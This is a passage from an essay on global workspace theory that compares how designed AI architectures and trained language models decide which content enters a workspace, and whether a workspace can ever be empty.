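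The theory therefore allows the workspace to be empty during wakefulness but does not require it, and it lacks a settled way to recognise when the workspace is empty. The blanking study treats a gap between ignitions as a possible gap in content, while the account that the Cogitate consortium tested allows a picture to stay in the workspace throughout such a gap. To show that a waking workspace is empty, researchers would need to distinguish content that persists silently from no content at all.

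## What happens when nothing wins in designed workspace systems

Researchers can't yet tell whether a brain's workspace is empty, but anyone who builds an artificial workspace has to specify a rule for entry, so we can examine what each rule does when every candidate is weak. Suppose candidates A, B and C have strengths of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. A rule that only compares candidates with each other will still pick one, whereas a threshold could reject all three.

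### The Conscious Turing Machine

In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020), the computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum turn Baars's theory into a formal model called the Conscious Turing Machine. About ten million processors compete to put a "chunk" into short-term memory, which serves as the workspace. A chunk contains a short message, called a gist, and a weight. The weight can be positive or negative, and its size is the processor's estimate of how important the message is. Short-term memory holds exactly one chunk at every tick of the machine's clock and sends it to all the processors.

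The competition works like a knockout tournament, with a new one starting at every tick. Every processor enters a chunk, neighbouring chunks compete in pairs, and each winner moves up one level. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2021) gives a time of about 2.3 seconds for a tournament with ten million processors and ten ticks a second. Because the tournaments overlap, a winner arrives every tenth of a second once the first has finished.

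A competition function, f, gives each chunk a strength of zero or more. In the simplest case, the strength is the size of the chunk's weight. When chunks with strengths a and b meet, the first wins with probability a/(a + b). If both strengths are zero, this formula divides zero by zero, as softmax does when every score is minus infinity. In that case, the Blums toss a fair coin, so every pairing, and therefore every tournament, has a winner.

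The winner of each pairing carries the combined strength of both chunks into the next round. Suppose A meets B, while C meets an empty chunk. A beats B with probability 2/3 and goes on with a strength of 0.03. It then beats C, which still has 0.01, with probability 3/4, so its overall chance is 1/2. In general, a chunk's chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

$$P(i)=\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

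B and C each win a quarter of the time. Strengths of 2, 1 and 1 would give the same odds, because multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change the odds. Like softmax, this rule can't reject a set of candidates for being weak overall.

The Blums also describe a deterministic version, in which the stronger chunk always moves up and the processor with the lower address wins ties. Because strengths accumulate there too, the starting positions can decide the result. If B meets C while A meets an empty chunk, both winners reach the next round with a strength of 0.02. B then beats A if its processor has the lower address, although B began with half A's strength.

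### Can an empty chunk win?

A processor with no information to submit can submit a NIL chunk, which has an empty gist and a weight of zero. Its strength is also zero, so it can win only if every chunk in the tournament has zero strength. If every pairing in the tree has two chunks, each processor then has the same chance of winning. The 2020 definition fills the whole tree with empty chunks at time zero. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) likewise gives an example in which a newborn machine's first broadcast has an empty gist.

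A strength of zero doesn't always mean that a processor has nothing to say. The 2021 paper allows competition functions that add the weight itself, multiplied by a constant between −1 and 1, to the size of the weight. If the constant is 1, a chunk with a weight of −5 has a strength of 5 − 5 = 0, however urgent its message. (The 2020 paper excludes constants of exactly 1 and −1, which avoids this problem.)

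Blum and Blum reject another function because it lets strong contents cancel each other. Suppose you see a ten-dollar note on the ground, but someone else picks it up. Your pleasure has a weight of 100 and your disappointment a weight of −100. If the function uses the absolute value of their sum, the pair's strength is zero. Neither feeling can enter short-term memory, and a chunk with a weight of 1 wins instead, so the workspace is not empty.

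An empty message can also win by being strong. In the Blums' account of sleep in the Conscious Turing Machine, a dedicated processor submits chunks with an empty gist and raises their intensity until they keep most other chunks out. Chunks from detectors of especially loud noises can still get through. The Blums describe the sleeping machine as "not conscious or barely so". As the need for sleep falls, the processor lowers the intensity, and dreams can enter. These empty chunks actively block other content, whereas a NIL chunk with zero strength gives way to anything. Dehaene and Changeux's simulation has no such blocking content at low arousal.

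### Thresholds that act after the broadcast

The winning chunk also carries the total intensity of all the chunks in its tournament. Every processor can divide this total by the number of processors to get the average intensity, which shows whether the candidates were weak overall. But the machine doesn't use this average to decide whether to broadcast.

In the 2020 version, if the intensity of the broadcast chunk reaches a fixed level, all processors must interrupt their work and pay attention, unless their work is relevant to the interruption. Since this intensity is the total for the tournament, many weak chunks can together cause an interruption. For example, the intensities of ten million chunks at 0.01 each add up to 100,000. A null option in a softmax has the same weakness, because many low-scoring items can together outweigh it.

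The 2024 version adds a threshold for the winner's own value. A processor that receives a chunk above its threshold must "unpack" it, which roughly means working out what the gist contains. Below the threshold, unpacking is optional. Blum and Blum say that the machine pays conscious attention to a chunk when all the processors receive it, and becomes consciously aware of it only if they all unpack it too. If A won with a value of 0.02, the machine would pay conscious attention to it but might not become consciously aware of it.

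In the neuronal workspace theory, the threshold comes before the broadcast. The Conscious Turing Machine reverses this order. The Blums compare ignition to the messages that processors exchange over direct links after a broadcast, but acknowledge that ignition in the neuronal theory is considerably more subtle. Their machine can keep any particular content out of short-term memory, but that memory always holds a chunk.

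### LIDA's thresholds and timers

LIDA, a cognitive architecture that Stan Franklin developed with Baars and other colleagues, treats when to broadcast and what to broadcast as separate decisions. Small programs called attention codelets look for particular kinds of content and form coalitions around them, each with a level of activation. Any of four triggers can start a broadcast:

1. One coalition's activation passes a threshold.
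2. The combined activation of all the coalitions passes a threshold.
3. No new coalition has arrived for a set time.
4. No broadcast has occurred for a set time.

Whichever trigger fires, the coalition with the highest activation wins.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.5. A's activation of 0.02 is too low for the first trigger, and the total of 0.04 is too low for the second, so LIDA at first broadcasts nothing. But if the three coalitions are still there when one of the timers runs out, LIDA broadcasts A. Without the timers, LIDA could broadcast nothing for as long as the coalitions stayed weak.

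LIDA's timers can only trigger the broadcast of a coalition that exists, so if all three have faded when a timer runs out, nothing is broadcast. If any coalition remains at that point, LIDA broadcasts one, even if it is weak.

The second trigger responds to the coalitions' combined activation, so it can start a broadcast even when no coalition is strong enough to start one alone. For example, sixty coalitions with activations of 0.01 each add up to 0.6, which is enough. LIDA then broadcasts only one of them.

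### A null input that can't stop the competition

Anirudh Goyal and colleagues included a null option in Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, a neural network they introduced in 2019. The network consists of small modules, each with its own memory. At each step, every module uses softmax attention to divide its weight between the actual input and a null input made of zeros. The network then runs a fixed number of modules, those that give the least weight to the null input. The others keep their memories unchanged until the next step.

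Suppose modules A, B and C assign weights of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 to the actual input and the rest to the null input, whose value is zero. The actual input is barely relevant to any of them. If the network runs one module per step, it still runs A, which gives the actual input the most weight. A then receives that input at 2 per cent of its full strength and updates its memory mainly from what was already there.

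The null input can therefore leave a module with almost nothing to read, but the network can still run that module. If the rule were instead to run only modules that give the null input less than half their weight, none of the three would run. Goyal and colleagues use the null weights only to rank the modules, so the comparison with "nothing" becomes a comparison between modules.

These modules have no common store, so the network isn't a global workspace. In 2021, Goyal and colleagues proposed a model in which specialist modules compete to write to a small shared memory that all of them can then read. In the version with strict competition, a fixed number of specialists, those with the highest scores, write at each step. The candidates don't include a null input, so with one writer per step, A, the highest-scoring specialist, writes to the shared memory however low its score.

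### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's language agent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, approach workspace systems from philosophy. They argue that if global workspace theory is correct, existing language agents could easily be made conscious, if they aren't already. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with components such as memory and planning so that it can pursue goals. To decide whether such a program qualifies, they reduce the theory to four conditions:

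1. The system has modules that process information in parallel.
2. The modules' representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence the result.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, including in ways that make them more coherent at a given moment and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results to enough of the modules.

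The second condition requires a competition but sets no minimum strength for entry. A competition function satisfies it whether it always admits the strongest candidate, here A, or admits nothing when every candidate is below some threshold. With a threshold, all three candidates can fail. The workspace need not be empty even then, because the third condition lets it maintain what it already holds.

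The conditions therefore allow an empty workspace but don't require one. They also don't require ignition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe ignition as a specific hypothesis about how the human brain takes information into the workspace, and they say their methods tend to favour more permissive conditions for consciousness.

Their summary of Baars suggests that a weak candidate could also fail after it enters the workspace. Baars held that a content stays stably in the workspace only if it is highly active and the modules that receive it respond with positive feedback. An agent built on this principle might admit A, broadcast it and then drop it because no module responded. If no other candidate did better, the workspace would then be empty.

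### Two language-model workspaces from 2026

In *CTM-AI* (2026), Yu, Zhao and colleagues, including the Blums, built a working system based on the Conscious Turing Machine. Its processors are language models that handle different tools or kinds of input, such as text, sound and video. Each processor rates its own message for relevance, confidence and surprise. The message's score is relevance plus confidence plus a fifth of surprise, so a message rated 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 scores 1.6.

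Usually fewer than ten processors are active, so the system doesn't need a tournament. It divides each score by a setting called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities with a softmax, and draws one winner at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, A wins 33.6 per cent of the time, and B and C win 33.2 per cent each. One candidate always wins in the original machine too, but it would choose A half the time, because its choice depends on the ratios between strengths, whereas the softmax depends on the differences.

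CTM-AI has a threshold but applies it only to the winner. If the winner's score is above the threshold, the system returns the winner's message as its answer. If not, it broadcasts the message to all the processors, which add it to their memories, and begins another round. After the last permitted round, it returns the latest winner whatever its score. This is almost the reverse of ignition, because the system broadcasts a winner only when it is weak.

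Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 2.2 in several tests on detecting sarcasm in video clips. The average ratings in the second round were 0.81 for relevance, 0.73 for confidence and 0.43 for surprise, which give a score of about 1.63. A typical message would therefore lead to another round rather than an answer.

The extra rounds seem to help. Allowing four rounds instead of one raised the system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 65.0 to 73.8. Removing the broadcast lowered the score by 3.5 points. This suggests that even a message too weak to serve as an answer can be worth broadcasting, because other processors can build on it. But the test removed every broadcast, so it doesn't show whether very weak messages help. Testing that would require a version that withholds messages below some minimum and continues to the next round.

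There is also some evidence that choosing among near-equal candidates hurts performance. When the researchers replaced the softmax draw with a purely random one, the F1 score fell from 72.2 to 66.8. At a temperature of 1, the draw between A, B and C is almost as random, so the competition would do little to find the best message.

*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) proposes Global Workspace Agents, a system in which a language model makes the final choice. In each cycle, one agent generates several candidate thoughts and another, the Critic, scores them from −5 to +5. A third, the Meta Agent, selects one winning thought, using the scores as advice rather than automatically taking the highest. It also decides whether the system should respond to the user or continue thinking.

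Even if the Critic gives every candidate −5, the Meta Agent has to select one. The option to continue thinking only postpones the response, and the system adds the winning thought to its short-term memory either way. If the scores are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the Meta Agent may choose a candidate that scored 0.01 over the one that scored 0.02, for reasons that the scores don't capture.

Shang includes a remedy for one kind of failure. When recent thoughts become too similar, the system makes the generating agent's output more random to produce different candidates. But this mechanism responds only to a lack of variety, so a varied set of poor thoughts doesn't activate it. The system also begins with a written scene instead of an empty memory, in which it sits in a quiet library in the evening with "no particular task". This resembles one interpretation of mind blanking, in which having nothing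 to do is itself a mental content.

### The same three candidates under every rule

The table shows what each system does with A, B and C, and what changes if all three are 40 times stronger. The assumed settings are thresholds of 0.5 in LIDA, one active module or writer per step in Goyal and colleagues' two models, and a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 2.2 in CTM-AI. The numbers mean different things in each system, so the table compares the systems' rules, not their performance.

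| System | Strengths 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | Strengths 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Turing Machine | Broadcasts A half the time, B or C otherwise | The same |
| Conscious Turing Machine, deterministic version | Broadcasts one, usually A, but starting positions can matter | The same |
| LIDA | Broadcasts nothing at first, then A when a timer runs out | Broadcasts A at once |
| Recurrent Independent Mechanisms | Runs A, which reads 2 per cent of the input | Runs A, which reads 80 per cent of the input |
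| Shared-workspace model | A writes to the shared memory | The same |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions | Allow either A or nothing to enter | Allow either, depending on the threshold |
| CTM-AI | Picks A 34 per cent of the time, broadcasts the winner and tries again | Picks A 43 per cent of the time, broadcasts the winner and tries again |
| Global Workspace Agents | Stores one thought, not necessarily A | The same |

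Among the systems with a fully specified rule, only LIDA holds back a broadcast because the candidates are weak, and its timers limit the delay. This is only weak evidence that a workspace must always have a winner, because practical aims explain some of the rules. The Blums limited short-term memory to a single chunk partly to keep their model simple, and CTM-AI must answer by its last round, even if the answer is poor.

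## Signs of thresholded access in trained language models

Researchers have to infer any rule for entry to a workspace in a trained language model from experiments. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that something like a workspace has developed in Anthropic's Claude models, although nobody designed it. This workspace, which they call the J-space, consists of the representations that a model is poised to put into words. Most of their experiments concern what the model does with this content, but several also bear on how content enters the J-space.

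### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words a state in the middle of the network tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

1. Take the residual stream at one layer and position, and calculate how a tiny change there would alter the final layer's stream at that position and every later one. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian matrix.
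2. Average the matrices over many positions and 1,000 texts. This removes effects that depend on one particular context.
3. Combine the average with the matrix that the model uses to turn its final stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result is one direction per token, called a J-lens vector. Moving the stream along it tends to raise that token's score.
4. To read a state, calculate its score for every token and rank the tokens.

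For a state h at layer ℓ, with $J_\ell$ as the averaged matrix and $W_U$ as the model's output matrix, the readout is

$$\text{lens}(h)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so combining enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that are sums of a small number of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a state accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

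### What the J-space does

In one prompt, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the J-lens readout of the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider component for an ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the intended answer for 70 per cent of 50 similar questions.

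The same content can also serve several purposes. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original concept was weak in the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues find this workspace-like behaviour only in layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. Earlier layers show little readable content, and the last few mainly prepare the next token.

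### An input between two countries

To look for ignition, the researchers gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the vectors for countries A and B, and α runs from 0 to 1. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, it measured how far the model's state lay along the line from its state for pure B to its state for pure A.

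In the early layers, this position changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38 on, the state stayed near one end or the other and switched abruptly at some value of α. For the most ambiguous mixtures, some sentences led to A and others to B, with few results in between. The split was especially clear in the J-space.

This resembles the all-or-none response that Sergent and colleagues recorded, but the experiments test different things. Their listeners either heard a vowel or missed it, whereas the model settles on one of two countries. Because the two weights in the mixture sum to one, one country always has a weight of at least 0.5, so the experiment could not detect an entry threshold of 0.45. The table compares a rule that always admits the stronger candidate with a rule that also requires that candidate to reach the threshold.

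| Input | Stronger candidate enters | Stronger candidate enters if above 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 A and 0.1 B | A | A |
| 0.6 A and 0.4 B | A | A |
| 0.4 A and 0.6 B | B | B |
| 0.3 A alone | A | Nothing |
| 0.1 A alone | A | Nothing |

The experiment covers only the kinds of input in the first three rows, where the two rules give the same result. It is good evidence of a sharp choice between contents, but not of a threshold that both could fail to meet.

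For a few layers before layer 38, unambiguous countries already ranked highly in the J-lens while ambiguous ones did not, and both candidates in an ambiguous mixture were therefore missing. By layer 38, a country appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures, so the ambiguity delayed entry without preventing it.

The abrupt switch also appeared in the model's full activity, measured without the J-lens, although it developed somewhat sooner in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues cite Janiak and colleagues, who found that middle layers generally respond to gradual changes in input with stable regions separated by sharp boundaries. The model may be correcting an unnatural input to the nearest familiar word, rather than admitting that word to a workspace.

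### Capacity and changes of topic

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much the J-space holds by rebuilding the residual stream, adding J-lens vectors one at a time until another vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction did. The median was about 25 vectors in the workspace layers. But several vectors can belong to one idea. After the model read only "shark", its readout also included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

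To count separate ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, with one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model seems to have represented the category rather than remembered each item.

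A change of topic quickly displaced the old content. When a list moved from animals to colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour. Within a category, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so distance in the text alone doesn't explain why the old words disappeared when the topic changed.

These results are evidence of competition, but part of the effect comes from using ranks. An animal word can drop out of the top 25 because colour words have grown stronger, even if its own strength hasn't changed. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern with lists of other lengths, but those lists have the same problem. It would be better to measure the strength of each animal vector before and after the topic changes.

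The competition is also less strict than in most accounts of ignition. Claude can hold two concepts in its J-space at the same position when told to think about both. It has more difficulty when one of the tasks is multi-step arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate, which suggests a shared limit rather than a rule that only one content can enter.

### Contents left out, and a J-space with no content

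There is clear evidence that some contents can stay outside the J-space. In one experiment, Claude continued passages whose lines were about the same width. It broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at many positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed one answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not change where Claude broke its lines.

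The model therefore had information about length and was using it, but that information entered the J-space only when the task required it. This resembles preconscious processing in people, but it doesn't show a threshold, because the question changed whether the information was required, not how strong it was.

An empty J-space is harder to detect. The J-lens readout ends in a softmax, so its probabilities always sum to one and some token always comes first. The normalisation before the softmax also removes most of the information about the state's strength, so a faint state and a strong state that point in the same direction can give the same list of words. The readout alone can't show that the J-space is empty, for much the same reason that softmax attention weights can't show that no token is relevant.

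The count of useful J-lens vectors is a better test because it can fall to zero. It is near zero in roughly the first third of the layers, where Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space empty. These layers come before the workspace begins, and the same pass goes on to fill the J-space in later layers. The early emptiness may also be partly an artefact. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that early layers may hold content in a form the J-lens can't read, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes a later variant, R-Lens, that reveals some concepts in earlier layers.

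A position in the workspace layers would be truly empty if no J-lens vector did better there than a random direction. The main results include no such case. Even telling the model not to think of something tends to add content. In a test with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept still appeared in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent.

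The researchers came closest to emptying the J-space when they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether sentences were grammatical, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero when they used the widest band. Its performance at summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

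A model can therefore still do a good deal with much of its J-space content missing. But the J-space usually holds more than ten active vectors, so removing ten may not empty it. Because the researchers removed the content, the experiment also doesn't show that the model ever reaches such a state on its own.

### Where a threshold could come from

Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that lets content into the J-space. But the J-space lies in the residual stream, which many heads and layers write to, so a threshold there need not come from any single softmax.

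Feed-forward layers are a plausible source of thresholded access. In the workspace layers, they amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They also contain nonlinear units that can respond weakly until their input passes some level. Unlike attention weights, the outputs of these units don't have to sum to one, so they can all be small at once. But the model normalises the stream first, so that level would depend partly on what else is in the stream.

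A sharp outcome can also build up over several layers. Suppose each layer squares the ratio between the strengths of two contents. A lead of 55 to 45 becomes 60 to 40 after one layer, 69 to 31 after two, 83 to 17 after three and 96 to 4 after four. A lead of 90 to 10 becomes 99 to 1 after a single layer. The final choice looks all-or-none, although each step is graded and the process has no threshold for overall strength. Ambiguous inputs take longer to settle, as they did in the experiment with countries.

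Attention does help distribute the content. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of workspace-layer heads that seemed best at copying J-space content between positions. When they switched these heads off, the model reported an inserted concept 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

A head that does nothing by attending to a sink leaves existing J-space content in place, and other parts of the model can still add more. Early layers have almost no J-space content, even though the weights of a standard softmax head sum to one there too. The sum-to-one constraint on each head therefore does not determine whether the J-space has content or what that content is.

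### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels between the J-space and the neuronal workspace in their limited capacity, wide connections and role in flexible reasoning. They exchanged drafts and ideas with the Anthropic team, which added some of the experiments in response to their questions.

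Even so, they write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". In later notes, they accept that the experiment with mixed countries shows a rapid shift to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They think this and the dual-task result point to a system of limited capacity, but find it unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

At first a capacity of 25 concepts seemed high to them, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. They suggested that many of the 25 might be facets of one object or scene, and the later experiments with lists support this. They also note that the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's activity, whereas their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons. They regard this difference as largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously.

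Dehaene and Naccache give more weight to the lack of autonomous activity. A brain remains active without a stimulus, while a transformer computes only in response to an input. They offer two partial substitutes. Successive layers may do some of what repeated loops do in the brain, and a model that writes text feeds each new token back into its next computation, so it can produce something like a stream of thought when it continues from its own output.

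In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, the workspace could be quiet but ready for a stimulus. A language model doesn't run between inputs, so its J-space could only be empty while the model was processing a token. Dehaene and Naccache also doubt that removing J-space content could reproduce the loss of consciousness in sleep or coma, because the model has nothing like the brain's mechanisms of vigilance.

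Some other proposed tests concern the J-space's function. In one adaptation, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words between them. Preliminary results suggest that suppressing the J-space impairs the model's prediction only when distracting words separate the two. This supports the idea that the J-space helps hold information over a delay, but it doesn't show how the information entered the J-space.

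### Selection in vision-language models

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang extend the J-lens to models that take both images and text. They apply one lens to the part of the model that processes the image and another to the language model that combines the image with a question.

The experiment used 100 photographs with three target objects each, and a question for each object that identified it without naming it. The language model's state was read just before it answered. Selection succeeded if the requested object's name ranked above the names of the other two, and a photograph counted only if this happened for all three questions at the same layer.

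In Qwen3-VL-8B, almost no photographs met this standard in the early layers, but the number rose sharply in the layers that Huang and Wang identify as the workspace. When they replaced the photographs with a plain grey image, the rise was much smaller, so most of the effect depended on what the photographs showed. They found a similar pattern across nine models from three families.

The measure is sensitive to changes in the question. If the question had no effect on the ranking, the same object would come first each time and at most one of the three questions could succeed. But the measure compares the three names only with each other. An object ranked 5,000th in the vocabulary would count as selected if the others ranked 6,000th and 7,000th. The experiment therefore shows that a question can make one content rank above another, but it does not show that the content has passed a threshold.

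The grey image is a useful case because it contains none of the objects in the questions, so a system that could select nothing might admit none of their names. The measure can't detect this outcome because it ranks three names, and one of them has to come first.

Another experiment suggests that a model may still have access to a content kept out of the J-space. Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B national flags and asked for the country's capital. Putting their largest set of the country's J-space components into a run with a grey image restored about 85 per cent of the correct answers. But these components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15 per cent of cases, so the model could usually reach the answer some other way.

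Gurnee and colleagues found stronger dependence on the J-space in Claude. Swapping the J-space part of an unspoken concept changed 61 per cent of answers as intended, while swapping the much larger remainder changed 28 per cent. The 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when they prevented the remainder from affecting the concept's J-space components. The two studies used different models, inputs and interventions, so the comparison is loose and leaves open whether other models rely on the J-space as much as Claude does.

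Huang and Wang also followed one small model through training, using a picture of a cup and a book. The names of both objects became readable early, but the model only later learned to favour the one in the question. This is a single example, and they acknowledge that their study doesn't identify how selected information reaches other processes.

### The graded-contrast test

Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a model the same picture at increasing levels of contrast. If entry into the J-space is all-or-none, the object should appear there suddenly at some contrast level, while activity in earlier layers grows steadily. Near that level, the strength of the object's representation should fall into two clusters, one high and one low.

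A model normally computes the same activity each time it receives the same input, so repeating one picture would not produce two clusters. The variation would have to come from small changes to the input, such as different visual noise or wording.

The researcher should also measure the strength of the object's J-space component, not only its rank. A word whose strength grows smoothly can jump thousands of places in rank when it passes many others of similar strength, which would make graded entry look like ignition.

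Huang and Wang's two lenses make such a test practical in models whose weights are public. The test could settle whether an object enters the J-space all-or-none, but if the object fails to enter, the J-space may still contain something else. The researcher would also have to count the active J-lens vectors at the lowest contrast, because words such as "grey" or "blank" might have taken the object's place.

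## Does a workspace need the option that no content wins?

In the neuronal workspace theory, a content can be too weak to enter the workspace, but softmax attention hands out its full weight even when every candidate is weak. Together these two claims suggest an argument that softmax can't be what controls entry:

1. Whether a content gains access depends on its strength, not only on its rank among rivals.
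2. So in some possible state, every candidate is too weak and none gains access.
3. Softmax attention gives out its full weight however weak the candidates are.
4. So softmax attention alone cannot be what grants access.

This argument combines claims that researchers make separately, and nobody appears to have published it as a whole. For example, Dehaene and Naccache treat a threshold for entry as a signature of conscious access, and Wang writes that a softmax head "cannot abstain".

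### Does strength matter, or only rank?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the role of attention with the attentional blink, in which an experimenter shows two targets in quick succession. Viewers miss the second target if they attend to the first, but see it if they ignore the first. The second target is equally strong in both cases, so the difference comes from competition with the first. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, the first target can stop the second from triggering ignition. Dehaene and Naccache mention a related effect, the psychological refractory period, in which attending to one thing delays awareness of another by hundreds of milliseconds. The delayed stimulus must be strong enough to enter the workspace, because it does enter later.

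Premise 1 allows rivals to matter, but to support it we need a content that fails because it is weak, not because a rival beats it. Such cases are hard to find. A masked word competes with the mask, and a faint vowel competes with the surrounding noise and the listener's own thoughts. If the background always supplies a candidate with a strength of 1, stimuli below 1 will lose to it and stimuli above 1 will win. An experimenter who varies only the stimulus will then find what looks like a threshold at 1, even if the system only ranks its candidates.

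| Stimulus | Background | Strongest candidate enters | Strongest candidate enters if it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | Stimulus | Stimulus |
| 0.8 | 1 | Background | Background |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Stimulus | Nothing |

The two rules give different results only in the last row, so the useful experiment is to weaken the background while keeping the stimulus the same. This is difficult because a weaker background also helps the senses register the stimulus, so the researcher would have to check that the early sensory response had not changed.

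Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, writes the threshold view as a formula, in which the probability of ignition depends on the strength s of the stimulus, a threshold $s_0$ and a steepness β:

$$P(\text{ignition}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s-s_0)}}$$

With a threshold of 0.5 and a steepness of 20, a strength of 0.4 leads to ignition 12 per cent of the time, and a strength of 0.6 leads to it 88 per cent of the time. The formula has no term for competing contents, so it expresses premise 1 in pure form.

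Rahbar's measurements don't test this formula, however. For 11 language models, Rahbar trained a simple classifier at each layer to detect a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the classifiers' accuracy plotted against depth in the network, not against input strength. A steep curve therefore means the information becomes readable within a few layers, which could happen even in a system that admits every input. Rahbar also varied input strength by corrupting the input, but the prediction that stronger inputs would give steeper curves failed.

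The steepness values are also hard to interpret. They averaged 113.1 for real properties and 11.8 when Rahbar shuffled the labels. By Rahbar's conversion, these correspond to transitions lasting about 0.04 and 0.37 of a layer. Since the model can be measured only once per layer, both would look like a jump from one layer to the next.

### What the published indicators require

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived four indicators from workspace theory in 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set them out as follows:

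1. The system has several specialised modules that can work in parallel.
2. It has a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and requires selective attention.
3. Information in the workspace is available to all the modules.
4. Attention depends on the system's current state, so that the workspace can query modules one after another to carry out complex tasks.

None of these indicators sets a minimum strength for entry, requires ignition or mentions an empty workspace. A system that always admits its highest-ranked candidate could have all four. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also compare two other lists, one by VanRullen and Kanai and one by Juliani and colleagues. Both lists require attention to select among the modules or their inputs, but neither requires a threshold.

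These lists weaken premise 1 as a claim about every possible workspace, but they don't refute it as a claim about the human one. Butlin, Long and colleagues' later article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses indicators to adjust our confidence that a system is conscious, so an indicator need not be a strict requirement, and a feature missing from the list may still matter. A threshold could be an essential feature of human consciousness or an incidental one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* discusses the underlying difficulty of telling essential features from incidental ones, called the Specificity Problem.

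Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that ignition is incidental. They ask what a workspace is useful for, and doubt that coherent action or efficient processing requires the nonlinear activity that neurons show. This is a good reason not to require brain-like ignition in a computer, but a weaker reason to reject a minimum strength for content to win, which a program can impose with a single comparison.

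Their views about capacity make an absolute standard harder to avoid. They imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand, and conclude that this person would be conscious of far more. David Chalmers likewise suggests in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that an AI system with enough capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without a limited workspace. But a ranking excludes a content only when there isn't enough room. If there are ten thousand places and five hundred candidates, even the faintest candidate gets in. Anyone who removes the limit on capacity must therefore accept that everything gains access, or exclude some contents on grounds other than rank.

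### From a threshold to an empty workspace

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Suppose a workspace always admits the strongest candidate, and admits others only if their strength is at least 0.5. With strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, two contents enter. With strengths of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, only the strongest does. Whether the second candidate enters depends on its strength, as premise 1 requires, yet the workspace is never empty.

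The argument needs two further assumptions to reach premise 2. The threshold must apply even to the strongest candidate, and it must be possible for all the candidates to fall below it at the same time. The second assumption would fail if, for example, the body supplied a constant signal that was strong enough to enter whenever nothing else was.

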